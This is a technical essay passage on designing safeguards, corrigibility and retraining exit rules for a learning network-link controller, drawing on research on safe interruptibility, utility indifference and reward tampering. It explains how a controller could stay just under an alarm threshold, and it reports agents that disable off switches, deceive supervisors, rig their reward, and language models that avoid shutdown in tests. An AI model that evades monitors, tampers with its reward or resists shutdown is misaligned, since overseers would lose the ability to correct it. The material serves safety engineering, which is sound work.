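The incentive affects behaviour only if the controller can foresee the switch, can influence it, and counts the rewards that follow it. The link controller described so far doesn't meet two of these conditions. It doesn't read the alarm, so it can't predict when a switch is near. It also scores each load only by what happens in the next minute, so a switch some hours later doesn't affect its estimates. A frozen model can't learn to avoid the safeguard either, though it may have learned to do so before engineers froze it.

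How much the controller stands to lose from a switch depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. If it discounts later rewards by 1 per cent a minute, it loses 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 points from a permanent switch to cautious loading, measured at the moment of the switch. But detection takes about eight hours, and discounted over that time the loss is only 14 points. If the controller discounts rewards by 0.01 per cent a minute, the loss is about 190,000 points even eight hours before the switch.

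More capable systems may meet all three conditions. In artificial tests, some present-day language models have acted to avoid being shut down or retrained.

### Staying just under the alarm

A controller can avoid triggering the safeguard without tampering with it. Suppose a far-sighted controller can read the CUSUM test's running total, which rises by 2.3 with each overload and triggers the alarm at 6.9. The controller could load the link aggressively while the total is zero, then load it normally after each overload until the total returns to zero.

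The aggressive spells would last 100 minutes on average and the normal ones about 342. The controller would average 85.7 points a minute under the faulty reward, compared with 84.5 for constant normal loading. It would set off the alarm at most once every 34 days on average. The operator would lose about 2,600 points a day in true value.

Hiding the total from the controller would make this harder to learn, but a controller that keeps a record of its own overloads could reconstruct it. Adding a weekly count of overloads works better. It would expose the pattern, which causes about 31 overloads a week, three times as many as normal loading.

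### Paying the controller for what it loses

Another approach is to remove the incentive by compensating the controller for the switch. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed this for an AI whose overseer holds a detonator. For outcomes in which the intervention happens, the AI's score u becomes:

v = u − U(intervention) + U(no intervention)

Each U is the average score the AI expects in that case. The correction makes the two averages equal, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds of an intervention. Armstrong preferred to tie the intervention to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI can't alter.

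Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, adapted the idea to a change of reward function. When the reward changes from R to R′, the controller receives a single payment:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the controller could have earned from then on under the old reward, and V(R′) is what it will earn under the new one. If future rewards are discounted by 1 per cent a minute, raising the overload penalty from 500 to 2,000 points requires a compensating reward of 9,000 − 8,300 = 700 points. This is more than the 550 points the controller would lose by using normal loading under the old reward, because the new reward also gives normal loading a lower score, 83 points a minute instead of 84.5.

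The compensation has to roughly match what the controller would lose from the switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that an agent is rewarded for preventing the switch if its payoff afterwards is too low, and for causing the switch if that payoff is too high. Suppose a switch would lose the link controller 700 points, and it can spend 50 points to cut the chance of a switch from 50 to 10 per cent. Without compensation, this saves it an average of 0.4 × 700 = 280 points, more than the 50 it spends. With compensation of 700, it saves nothing. With compensation of 900, the controller could spend 50 points to raise the chance from 50 to 90 per cent and gain an average of 0.4 × 200 = 80 points.

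Even compensation of the right size leaves two problems that Soares and colleagues identified. One is that the controller has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the interface that lets the safeguard change the reward uses some processing time, and removing it would earn the controller an extra 0.1 points a minute. Without the interface, the link would stay on aggressive loading after the alarm, which would earn 8 points a minute less than normal loading under the new reward. But the formula raises the compensation to cover that loss, so the controller still gains 0.1 points a minute by removing the interface.

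The other problem is that the controller can gain by causing interventions when it has bad luck. In their example, an agent receives 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Because the button then stays unpressed only after heads, the compensation for a press is 10 points, and the agent expects 10 however the coin lands. A link controller with this kind of compensation could gain by setting off the alarm whenever traffic slumped. Soares and colleagues thought calculating the expected values differently might fix this problem, but they saw no easy fix for the first.

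If lucky early trials have led the controller to value aggressive loading at 95 points a minute, it expects 9,500 points from staying with the old reward, and compensation of 700 points leaves it 500 short. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore base the calculation on the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. They also note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation, so its reward gives it no reason to leave the compensation in place. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), an agent may still gain by avoiding the point where someone can switch it off if designers calculate the compensation only once it reaches that point.

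Compensation would give a controller that doesn't look ahead an incentive it didn't have before. The simple link controller would record the 700 points as part of the reward for the minute when the alarm sounded. If the safeguard reset after each alarm, aggressive loading would appear to earn an extra 1.4 points a minute.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes going further and giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it would turn itself off if it escaped human control. The paper discusses the objection that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, and argues that the problem is not so serious. On a network, though, causing overloads may be the easiest way to bring about a shutdown.

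### Learning methods that ignore interventions

A controller's learning method can also determine whether it adapts to interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time. If the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, and it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

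Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a similar method, is not. Q-learning updates each value using the highest estimate in the next state, whereas Sarsa uses the estimate for the action actually taken next.

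Suppose the link controller values aggressive loading at 9,000 points, and the safeguard imposes cautious loading for the next minute, which the controller values at 8,980. Q-learning's target for the present minute is 90 + 0.99 × 9,000 = 9,000, the same as it would be without the safeguard. Sarsa's is 90 + 0.99 × 8,980 ≈ 8,980, because it uses the action the safeguard imposed. Over many interventions, Sarsa therefore learns lower values for situations that tend to precede one, and starts to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong propose having Sarsa use an action drawn from its own policy instead, whatever the safeguard actually did.

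The proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action, so the safeguard can't interrupt it every time. In one version, an interruption requested at step t takes effect with probability 1 − c/ln t, where c is at most 1. If c is 1 and the controller decides once a minute, that probability is 86 per cent after a day and only 92 per cent after a year. Operators would not accept a safeguard that failed one time in 13, so the controller would need to try the blocked actions in a simulator instead.

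The definition also assumes that the reward function is correct, so on the link engineers would still have to correct the overload penalty.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested a wider range of methods in three small simulated worlds. In one, the agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, and could cheat in either. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first checked whether it would cheat in the simulation, and stopped it if so. Another world had an off switch that the agent could disable, and the third had a bottle of whisky that made the agent's later moves partly random.

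| Learning method | Behaviour under the supervisor | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, or Sarsa with the remedy | Chooses the real task, would cheat in both, gets stopped | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and cheats there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in the simulation, cheats in the real task | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies adjust the whole policy according to its total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions. They earned the most reward by learning to deceive the supervisor in all 100 training runs. Engineers could accidentally make a similar selection by training twenty controllers alongside a safeguard and keeping the one that scored highest.

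As the whisky example shows, a method that ignores the safeguard's changes to its actions also ignores other changes to them, such as those from a damaged actuator. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes choose which changes to its actions a Q-learner ignores. If the records show the action the Q-learner proposed and treat the change as part of the environment, it learns to account for the change. When a safeguard intervenes, engineers should therefore record the action that was carried out, so that the Q-learner ignores the intervention.

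### Several controllers at once

A controller can learn from interventions on other controllers. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never does so when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because that keeps both cars moving fast. Adam still has full control of the brake but no longer dares to use it, even when there is snow on the road.

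Controllers on neighbouring links could also learn to prevent the intervention. Suppose a safeguard avoids imposing cautious loading on one link when the next link's queue is nearly full, because the diverted traffic would overflow that queue. If both links' controllers receive more reward when the safeguard doesn't intervene, the next link's controller may learn to keep its queue nearly full.

Using a safely interruptible method in each controller separately doesn't solve this. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such methods can work if every controller observes the actions of all the others and learns the value of the combination. Controllers that see only their own actions learn their neighbours' interrupted behaviour as if it were normal, so they need a signal during interruptions to exclude the affected records from learning. A safeguard should therefore signal its interventions to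 the learning processes of neighbouring controllers as well as to that of the controller it protects.

### Leaving interventions out of the data

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that their way of removing records preserves what the controllers would have learned without interruptions. Careless removal can distort what they learn, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias.

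Suppose the safeguard on the link steps in after every overload, and engineers delete the records of each intervention along with the minute that triggered it. The remaining records contain no overloads, so aggressive loading appears to be worth 95 points a minute, however large the penalty for an overload. Engineers should delete only the minutes in which the safeguard chose the load, and keep the overload that triggered the intervention.

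A subtler bias remains if the safeguard intervenes mostly at busy times, because discarding the intervention records then leaves mostly records from quiet times. Engineers can correct for this by giving more weight to the remaining records from busy times. Or they can keep the intervention records and credit each result to the load the safeguard chose, as the remedy for shielding does.

### Judging the future by the present reward

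So far the controller could only influence the safeguard's decision, but a controller with wider access might also change its own reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows that its incentive to do so depends on how it evaluates plans. The table applies this analysis to a far-sighted version of the link controller, whose overload penalty engineers are about to raise from 500 to 2,000 points.

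| How the controller evaluates plans | Points per minute | What it gains by |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever reward it will receive | 95 with no penalty, 90 now | Deleting the penalty |
| By its present reward, allowing for how a new reward would change its behaviour | 84.5 after the correction, 90 now | Blocking the correction |
| By its present reward, as if it would always follow that reward | 90 either way | Neither |

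Only the third design gives the agent no reason to influence the correction. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent's reward function wrongly favours collecting rocks over diamonds until the agent passes a user, who corrects it. An agent of the second kind avoids the user and collects rocks, while one of the third kind makes no effort to avoid the user and collects diamonds once corrected.

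The result depends on assumptions that a network may not meet, such as that the reward settings affect only the controller. If neighbouring controllers read those settings and route traffic accordingly, the controller could gain by changing them. The third design also gives the controller no reason to protect its reward from accidents or attackers, so an operator who chooses it has to protect the reward settings by other means. This is easier than dealing with a controller that resists corrections.

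### Steering what the controller will be rewarded for

Some safeguards set the reward from evidence gathered while the controller runs, and the controller may be able to influence that evidence. Suppose engineers review the link for one day. If they count five or more overloads, they set the penalty at 2,000 for the next 30 days. Otherwise they leave it at 500. A far-sighted controller that loads the link normally on the review day gives up 7,920 points under the old reward but almost certainly keeps the lower penalty. It then earns 90 points a minute instead of 83, a gain of about 302,000 points over the 30 days.

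Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a process like this *riggable*. It is *unriggable* if, on average, the controller ends up with the same reward function whatever policy it follows:

Σ P(h | π) · R̄(h) is the same for every policy π

Here h is a complete record of what happens, P(h | π) is its probability under policy π, and R̄(h) is the average reward function the process would choose after h. The condition must also hold from any point partway through. On the link, the expected penalty is about 500 if the controller loads normally during the review and about 2,000 if it loads aggressively, so the review fails the test.

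An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. In one of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the rule will reward a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

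The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change. The agent's actions can then reveal the right reward but not alter it.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated agent that had to find out from its parents whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking and took the banker's reward. By its own measure it scored 4.9 points, but its true score was −0.1. The agent used Q-learning, so Q-learning does not prevent this behavior when the process that sets the reward is part of the agent's environment.

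Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to use the reward that the process would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. For the link, engineers could set the penalty from the repair costs of overloads on similar links that the controller doesn't run. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an operator who wants to be able to correct the reward after an unforeseen accident has to accept some of that risk. The operator can reduce it by basing corrections on evidence the controller can't affect.

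### Keeping the safeguard out of reach

The most useful precaution is ordinary access control that denies the controller permission to change the overload counter, the alarm threshold, the reward settings or the store of approved models. This is easy to enforce for the link controller, which can only choose among three loads. It takes more care with a controller that can run scripts or change network settings, because a script or a settings change might cut off the safeguard's measurements.

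Penalising tampering is a weaker defence. Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty encourages a capable agent to search for forms of tampering that the penalty doesn't cover, and that designers should instead remove the incentive to tamper. Engineers can remove much of it by choosing a learning method that ignores interventions and a controller that looks no further ahead than its job requires.

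Engineers can also use a simulator to test for an incentive to avoid the intervention. One way is to give the controller an extra action that delays the alarm but slightly lowers its reward and has no other use. If the controller learns to take that action when the safeguard is on but not when it is off, it has learned to avoid the intervention. Engineers should repeat the test as the controller learns, since a controller that ignores the extra action today may learn to use it later.

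## Retraining the controller and returning it to service

After the safeguard intervenes, the operator needs an exit rule, which sets the conditions for returning control to the AI controller. Without one, the safeguard can do more harm than the fault. On the invented link, a cautious fallback that never ends scores 7,200 points a day less than the faulty controller would, and 18,720 less than a repaired controller that loads the link normally.

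A rule that is too loose makes the link switch back and forth between modes. Suppose each handover loses 500 points because queues build up and neighbouring links have to adjust. Normal loading earns 13 more points a minute than cautious loading, so returning the controller to service is worthwhile only if it then runs for at least about 39 minutes (500 / 13). If the fallback takes over again, the second handover raises the break-even time to 77 minutes. A safeguard that changed controllers every half hour would lose 610 points an hour compared with leaving the fallback in place.

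The controller should return to service only after retraining and tests show that it is fit, not as soon as the alarm clears. Cautious loading causes no overloads, so the CUSUM total falls back to zero in about 13 hours even if nobody has repaired the controller.

How urgently the controller needs to return to service depends on the fallback. If an approved model is already loading the link normally, the operator loses only the ability to adapt to later changes in traffic.

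### Retraining on the actions that failed

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the controller during the takeover and then returns control automatically:

1. The neural controller proposes an action. If that action could bring the system, within one time step, to a state from which the baseline controller can't guarantee safety, the baseline takes over.
2. The rejected action goes into the training records with a large negative reward, although the equipment never carries it out.
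3. While the baseline runs the system, the neural controller keeps proposing actions in *shadow mode*, which means that they have no effect. A simulator works out what each one would have done, and the neural controller learns from the result.
4. Control returns when a simulation shows no further takeover within a set number of steps, or when the system is far enough from danger.

The neural controller learns only while the baseline is in charge, so it behaves as a fixed model whenever it runs the equipment.

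Phan and colleagues tested this in simulation on a rover crossing an obstacle field, an artificial pancreas that doses insulin, and a cart balancing a pendulum. They ran each neural controller without the baseline from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. In the table, a run is a failure if the controller chose an action that should have triggered a takeover.

| System | Retraining updates | Failures before | Failures after | Average return before | Average return after |
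|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 70,974 | 100 | 8 | −9,137 | −684 |
| Artificial pancreas | 61 | 1,000 | 0 | 824 | 2,402 |
| Pendulum | 4,477 | 976 | 0 | 1,711 | 4,547 |

The rover gives the most useful evidence, because the researchers deliberately undertrained the other two controllers, which left a lot to fix. Its updates came from 456 takeovers in 10,000 runs. By comparison, three million more steps of ordinary training still left 78 failures. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that retraining during takeovers concentrates on states close to danger, while ordinary training starts from random states. The pancreas controller's 61 updates are hard to reconcile with the 250 runs that triggered a takeover, because each of those runs should have produced at least one update.

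After 20,000 retraining updates, the rover's failures had fallen from 100 to 79, but its average return had worsened to −9,969 and the number of runs that timed out had risen from 35 to 49. An exit rule that counted only failures would have accepted this controller. Eight failures remained at the end of retraining, so the baseline has to stay ready after the controller returns to service.

The penalty on rejected actions was essential in a separate pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues. They trained some controllers on the baseline's safe action wherever it had replaced an unsafe one. When tested without the baseline, these controllers failed in all 1,000 runs, while controllers penalized for the unsafe action failed in none. The result held for both learning algorithms they tried. Crediting the reward to the action the safeguard chose keeps the value estimates accurate, but the controller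 learns nothing about the action the safeguard rejected.

On the link, a block on aggressive loading could serve as the trigger. If every blocked proposal scored −2,000 points, the controller would soon stop proposing aggressive loading, even if the overload penalty stayed at 500. But the faulty penalty would still affect its other choices. In hot weather, the controller would value normal loading at 80 points a minute instead of the true 65, and would choose it when cautious loading was better. Engineers therefore have to correct the reward before they retrain.

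### Two ways to collect retraining data

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied the same design to a solar generator in a simulated microgrid, a small power network that can run on its own. The controller had to keep the voltage within 3 per cent of its target. Their safeguard relies on a *barrier certificate*, a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and that the baseline controller can always keep from turning negative. Control returns to the neural controller when

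h ≥ m · η · |rate of change of h|

Here η is the length of a control step, 3.2 milliseconds, and m is a number of steps that engineers choose. The safety margin must be large enough to last m steps at its current rate of change. Every measurement must also be at least m steps away from its operating limit.

Damare and colleagues compared two kinds of training record for periods when the baseline is in control. Off-policy retraining uses the action the baseline took and the actual result. Shadow-mode retraining uses the action the neural controller would have taken and a simulated result. Both methods helped about equally, so the researchers prefer off-policy retraining because it needs no simulator.

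That preference would not suit the link. None of the 1,440 records from a day of cautious loading would show normal loading, so the controller would learn nothing about the action it is supposed to return to. The off-policy method probably worked in the microgrid because both controllers adjust the same voltage over a continuous range, so the baseline's actions are often similar to good ones.

The value of m also affected how much the controller learned. For each of three network layouts, the researchers searched 100,000 starting states and found between five and eight in which a slight manipulation of the readings made the neural controller fail. With m at 2, the baseline kept control for seven or eight steps on average, and the retrained controllers still failed in some of those states. With m at 3 or 4, the baseline kept control for 11 to 19 steps, which gave more time for retraining,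 and the retrained controllers failed in none of them. But the controllers had retrained on these same states, so the test doesn't show how they would handle a new manipulation.

### Preventing repeated switching

The usual way to prevent rapid switching is to use separate thresholds for taking control from the learning controller and giving it back. In Phan and colleagues' rover, at full speed, the learning controller loses control if its next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, and regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Hamadanian and colleagues' two queue limits, 50 and 3, work the same way. With a single threshold, small fluctuations around it would keep switching the controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes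 the same problem in filters that correct single actions. Near a safety boundary, the correction can toggle on and off so quickly that it wears out the machinery.

The minimum dwell time introduced earlier for switching between approved models also limits how often control can change. On the link, engineers could set it at 77 minutes, so that even a return that ended in another takeover would make up for the losses from both handovers. As before, an emergency switch to the fallback should be exempt.

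If a minimum dwell time is the only condition for returning control to the learned controller, a robot could make the same mistake after every return and never reach its goal. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) therefore adds a condition on progress, measured by a score V that falls to zero as the robot reaches its goal. A bad action by the learned controller can raise V before the recovery controller takes over, and the paper calls this increase a debt. The learned controller regains control only after the minimum dwell time has passed and V has fallen since the takeover by more than the largest possible debt.

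Suppose V is 100 at the first takeover, a bad action can add at most 6, and recovery must remove at least 10. Each later takeover starts at least 4 points lower than the one before, so at most 25 can follow the first. Heydari Shahna and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that switching eventually stops and the robot reaches its goal, provided the bound on the debt is correct and each spell of control ends.

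In 20 simulated runs, the robot reached its goal every time with the progress condition and 18 times without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also ran 24 trials with a real 6,000-kilogram robot. The recovery controller took control eight times and returned it each time. The researchers did not check whether the real robot met the conditions of the proof.

Engineers could treat a link's backlog similarly, even though a link has no destination. If a period of poor performance can add 600 waiting requests before the safeguard reacts, the fallback should clear more than 600 before the controller resumes control.

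### Handing over gradually

A sudden change of controller can do harm even when both controllers are sound. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, cite the example of a heart pacemaker that jumps from 65 to 120 beats a minute and makes the patient dizzy. They mix the two controllers' commands instead:

action = w · (learned controller's action) + (1 − w) · (fallback's action)

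The test vehicle was a remote-controlled car that could steer by a neural network or by conventional lane detection. A Q-learning program set the speed and adjusted w, the weighting between the two steering methods, in steps of 0.05. It gave the network a weight of about 0.95 on straight sections and 0.8 in bends. The car left the track 60 per cent less often than with the network alone, and drove faster. However, the weights changed throughout each lap, so the experiment tested combined driving rather than a return to service after a failure.

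Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend mixing two controllers' commands only in systems that can tolerate an occasional breach of their limits. Jäger and colleagues explain that a mixture is hard to prove safe because the two commands may cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the averaged command leads straight into it.

The link has only three loads, so there is nothing to average. An operator with many links can get a similar effect by first returning the controller to a few of them.

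### Learning again on a budget

A controller that resumes learning has to try actions whose value it doesn't know. Conservative exploration limits how much these trials can cost. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to be more than 10 per cent below its usual revenue at any time. Their guarantee is

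total expected reward after t steps ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀, for every t

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the fraction the operator is willing to lose. The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each step of baseline behaviour adds αμ₀ to it, and trials of worse actions use it up.

On the link, let the baseline be an approved model that loads normally and earns 83 points a minute.

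| Allowed loss α | Required average | Budget from a day of normal loading | Aggressive loading this pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.7 | 11,952 points | No limit |
| 5% | 78.9 | 5,976 points | 26 hours |
| 1% | 82.2 | 1,195 points | 2.8 hours |

Even an allowance of 10 per cent would let the original fault continue indefinitely, because aggressive loading is worth 75. Engineers should compare α with the faults they have already seen. They also have to correct the overload penalty first, because with the penalty at 500, aggressive loading appears to earn more than the baseline and add to the budget.

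The learner doesn't know these values at the start, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of each trial's reward and runs the baseline whenever the trial might exceed the allowed loss of reward. It counts an untried action as worth zero, so with α at 1 per cent, a day of normal loading allows only 14 minutes of that action. Even zero may be too optimistic on the link, where a load that caused an overload every ten minutes would average far less.

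The guarantee slows learning by an amount proportional to 1/α in the worst case. It still slows learning much less than running the baseline until the budget covers everything that could go wrong later.

An action on a real network also affects what happens next. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the guarantee to that case by comparing the expected reward of all the policies used so far with what the baseline would have earned from the same starting point. Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget at once, because a failed trial can leave the system in a state the baseline would never have entered. On the link, for example, normal loading earns less reward than usual while it clears the queues left by a bad trial.

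Garcelon and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated warehouse, where it chose how much stock to order each month. The algorithm never broke the guarantee, while an ordinary learner often did early on, especially when α was small. The ordinary learner found a good policy sooner. Each run took 70,000 decisions, which would be about seven weeks on the link. The theory assumes the system can eventually get from any state to any other, so it does not cover permanent damage such as a burnt-out link.

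The guarantee covers average reward, as *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) points out, so a single unlucky overload can still push the actual total below the limit. That paper also lets the operator set a fixed reserve at the start. With α at 1 per cent, a reserve of 1,000 points would allow 12 minutes of an untried load before the baseline had added anything to the budget. Old records improve the estimates but don't add to the budget.

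Second, the baseline's value may change during the day. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) handles this by comparing each choice with what the baseline would have earned in the same conditions, so the controller isn't penalized for low earnings on a quiet night.

Third, a budget that accumulates indefinitely can allow a long failure. With α at 1 per cent, thirty days of normal loading would build up enough budget for three and a half days of continuous aggressive loading. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by applying the limit to every episode separately. Engineers could also cap the budget at one day's worth.

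### The order of return

These methods can be used to return the controller to service in stages. The sequence below is a proposal for an operator with 200 similar links. It combines tested parts but has not been tested as a whole.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Engineers know the cause, have corrected the reward, and have tested the retrained model in a simulator | The engineer who led the diagnosis |
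| Control of 20 links, learning off | A day of shadow proposals without aggressive loading | The manager on duty |
| Control of all links, learning off | The model passes the approval test on the 20 links, including at the evening peak | The service's owner, after a review by someone who did not retrain the model |
| Learning on | A week of full service at the healthy overload rate, a rollback that works, and a limit on losses | The service's owner and the person responsible for the safeguard |

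A day of shadow running produces 1,440 proposals for each link. If none is for aggressive loading, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the controller would choose it less than 0.2 per cent of the time. This estimate applies only to conditions under the fallback, whose cautious loading keeps queues short. The controller is never tested on the longer queues that its own choices would cause.

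The second stage resembles a test on a small percentage of traffic, which Wu and colleagues describe as standard practice at internet companies. In half an hour, twenty links can accumulate the 598 minutes that the shortest approval test requires, but under only one set of conditions, so the trial should last at least a day. An operator with a single link could give the controller 144 minutes a day, at varying hours. Each session would gain 1,872 points over cautious loading and lose 1,000 to handovers, and the test would finish on the fifth day.

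In a week of full service, a link at the healthy rate has about ten overloads, and a link at a rate of 0.005 has about fifty. A limit of 20 clearly separates the two. It would also usually catch the controller described earlier that stays just under the alarm.

The last stage needs the most senior approval, because every earlier test used a fixed model, and learning will change it. Phan and colleagues' design avoids this problem by not letting the neural controller learn while it is in control. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) instead describes a controller that learns in the running plant, with a verified "teacher" controller that takes over when safety requires it and corrects unsafe learning. An operator with many links could, as suggested earlier, have a copy of the model learn on a few of them, within a budget.

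If the trigger fires at any stage, the controller should go back to shadow running and wait for an engineer. Faster systems can't wait for one. In Damare and colleagues' microgrid, control returned to the neural controller after roughly 20 to 60 milliseconds, too soon for anyone to approve it. In such systems, people have to approve the exit rule in advance, along with a maximum number of automatic returns before the neural controller stays off.
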